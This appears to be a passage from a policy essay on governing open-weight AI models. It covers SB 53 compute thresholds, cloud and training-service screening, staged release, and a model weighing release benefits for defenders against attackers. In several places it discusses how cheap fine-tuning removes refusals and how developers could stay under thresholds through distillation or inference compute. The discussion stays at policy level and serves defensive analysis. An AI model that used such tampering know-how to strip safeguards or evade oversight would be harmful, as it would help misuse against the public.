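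The blog's reading seems stronger because a separate definition limits "frontier developer" to a person who has personally used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model. A modified frontier model could therefore still be a frontier model even if the person who modified it is not a frontier developer. At 40% of peak speed, 10^26 operations would cost about $190 million on rented H100s. A group with $5 million could afford less than 3% of that.

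The original developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of its own model. The blog post raised the concern that modifications by other people would also trigger this duty, but under the final wording the duty applies when a frontier developer deploys the modified model.

Before SB 53, California considered a bill that would have had a new state agency set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuned models, according to a State Assembly analysis. That bill also listed removing safeguards as a post-training modification. SB 53 has no separate threshold, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day need further legislation.

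Any compute threshold also relies on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to check reported compute, or to detect developers who used fine-tuning or distillation to stay below a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a developer can stay below a threshold and still reach frontier capability by using more compute at inference, since none of the rules it reviewed imposes duties at that stage.

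### Which controls still work?

Laws on developers are only one way to limit misuse. Other organisations can intervene when someone rents chips, pays for training or downloads a model:

| Control | What it can do | Can an attacker with their own hardware avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Check customers and notice large jobs | Yes |
| Hosted training services | Screen data and rollouts, test the finished model | Yes |
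| Download sites | Remove altered models | Yes, by altering the original themselves |
| Staged release | Delay public access to the weights | No, until the weights are public |
| Filtered training data | Make missing knowledge expensive to restore | No |
| Preparation in the wider world | Make attacks fail or do less damage | No |

An attacker's own hardware can be a single consumer graphics card, which was enough for PocketRL-27B. Attackers still need a data centre only for long agent training or very large models.

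Cloud providers are best placed to notice those larger projects. A customer who rents 512 GPUs for three weeks, as MiniMax did for M1, is easy to spot, while the longest Deep Ignorance attack fits in nine hours on one H100 and looks like any other small job. Better methods will make large projects harder to notice too. At the central rate, a run that takes 100,000 GPU-hours in 2026 will take about 2,600 in 2030, or 40 hours on 64 GPUs.

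*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes building controls into chips so that they record training runs and limit jobs that lack such a record. This could restrict attackers who own their hardware, but only if they buy new chips. To stop a $25 attack, the limit would also have to be so low that it would interfere with ordinary research.

### Screening by training services

A company that hosts training, such as Thinking Machines, can see more of what its customers are doing than a cloud provider can, because it runs the model itself. It can inspect the rollouts and see what the customer is rewarding, even if the prompts look harmless. It can also test whether the trained model still refuses dangerous requests.

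Such screening is unreliable so far. Casper and colleagues describe detecting deliberately disguised harmful training data as an open problem. Testing the finished model would catch some of what data screening misses, but it would also flag innocent customers, because even harmless training can weaken refusals. The service could restore the refusals instead of rejecting the job.

Turning a customer away at least raises their costs. If the sevenfold gap between hosted and rented prices for Gnani.AI's RL run is typical, it could deter an individual with little money or technical skill, but not a determined group.

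### Using a delay to prepare

In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few people or offers the model through its own service before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that the service could let customers train the model during this period. If the developer left the training data unrestricted, it could learn what people would do with the weights, and attackers would have little reason to disguise their data.

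A delay also gives defenders time, for example to find and fix software flaws with the model's help. Commey counts an early-access period as successful if the chosen defenders deploy their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Under his assumptions, the chance of success is:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish deploying, λ is the yearly rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the early-access period in years. With his illustrative λ of 0.95, the formula gives:

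| Early access | Defenders need three months on average | Defenders need a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 20% |
| 6 months | 74% | 32% |
| 12 months | 80% | 44% |

Fast defenders with three months do better than slow defenders with a year, so a developer that delays a release should give early access to people who can act quickly, such as the maintainers of widely used software. Cheaper training would also help attackers build substitutes. If λ doubled, the chance for fast defenders with six months would fall from 74% to 64%.

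Some preparations work whether an attacker trained a model cheaply, stole one or used none. Companies can patch software faster and monitor their networks for intruders, and suppliers can check who is buying dangerous biological materials. These measures take time and money, however, and some of the people who need them most will not have early access to new models.

### The dispute over withholding weights

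The case for withholding weights is that release is permanent and helps people who could not otherwise have obtained the model. Commey points out that withholding also delays defenders. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, compared with about 1.43 years for defenders. If release is equally useful to both, at the one-year mark it adds 50% of the model's usefulness to defenders and 39% to sophisticated attackers.

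That is an advantage of only 11 percentage points, and opportunistic attackers could easily cancel it, because they gain nearly all the model's usefulness from a release. Suppose sophisticated attackers do as much harm with a given amount of capability as defenders do good. Release is then beneficial on balance only if opportunistic attackers do less than about 11% as much harm with the same amount. This leaves out permanent losses, which count against release, and wider benefits such as privacy and research, which count for it.

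The substitution rates are illustrative, and Commey does not claim that release is generally better. Each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, is best under some assumptions. His model also allows for the possibility that safeguards on released weights deter opportunistic attackers, but this deterrence may be weak because copies with the safeguards removed are easy to download.

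*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues more broadly against restricting open-weight models. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. Open weights let people elsewhere adapt a capable model on ordinary servers without sending their data to a foreign company. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, demand may move to unmonitored services, foreign providers and smuggled chips. US authorities broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

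The argument about access is convincing, but the evidence that restriction reduces safety is less direct. Chip smuggling shows that people evade export controls, and surveys show that employees use chatbots their employers have banned. Neither shows how many attackers would find a substitute if a developer withheld a particular model's weights.

The UK AI Security Institute recommends combining several measures because none offers a guarantee. Its researchers consider filtering training data and auditing models with full access to their weights especially important. Filtering reduces what a released model can do, and the audits show how dangerous it could become after tampering. The researchers also support staged release, customer checks and, for high-risk systems, not releasing the weights. Their rankings of these measures are best guesses, but the evidence on tampering supports them better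 than it supports relying on refusals or compute thresholds.

Falling costs do not clearly favour either side of the dispute. If cheap RL lets opportunistic attackers build their own substitutes, withholding a model delays them less. At a substitution rate of 0.5 a year, a released model would, after one year, add 61% of its usefulness to what they could do without it, instead of nearly all of it. But cheap RL also lets them do more with any weights they download. This second effect probably outweighs the first for very large models, because opportunistic attackers could afford to alter such a model long before they could afford to train one.
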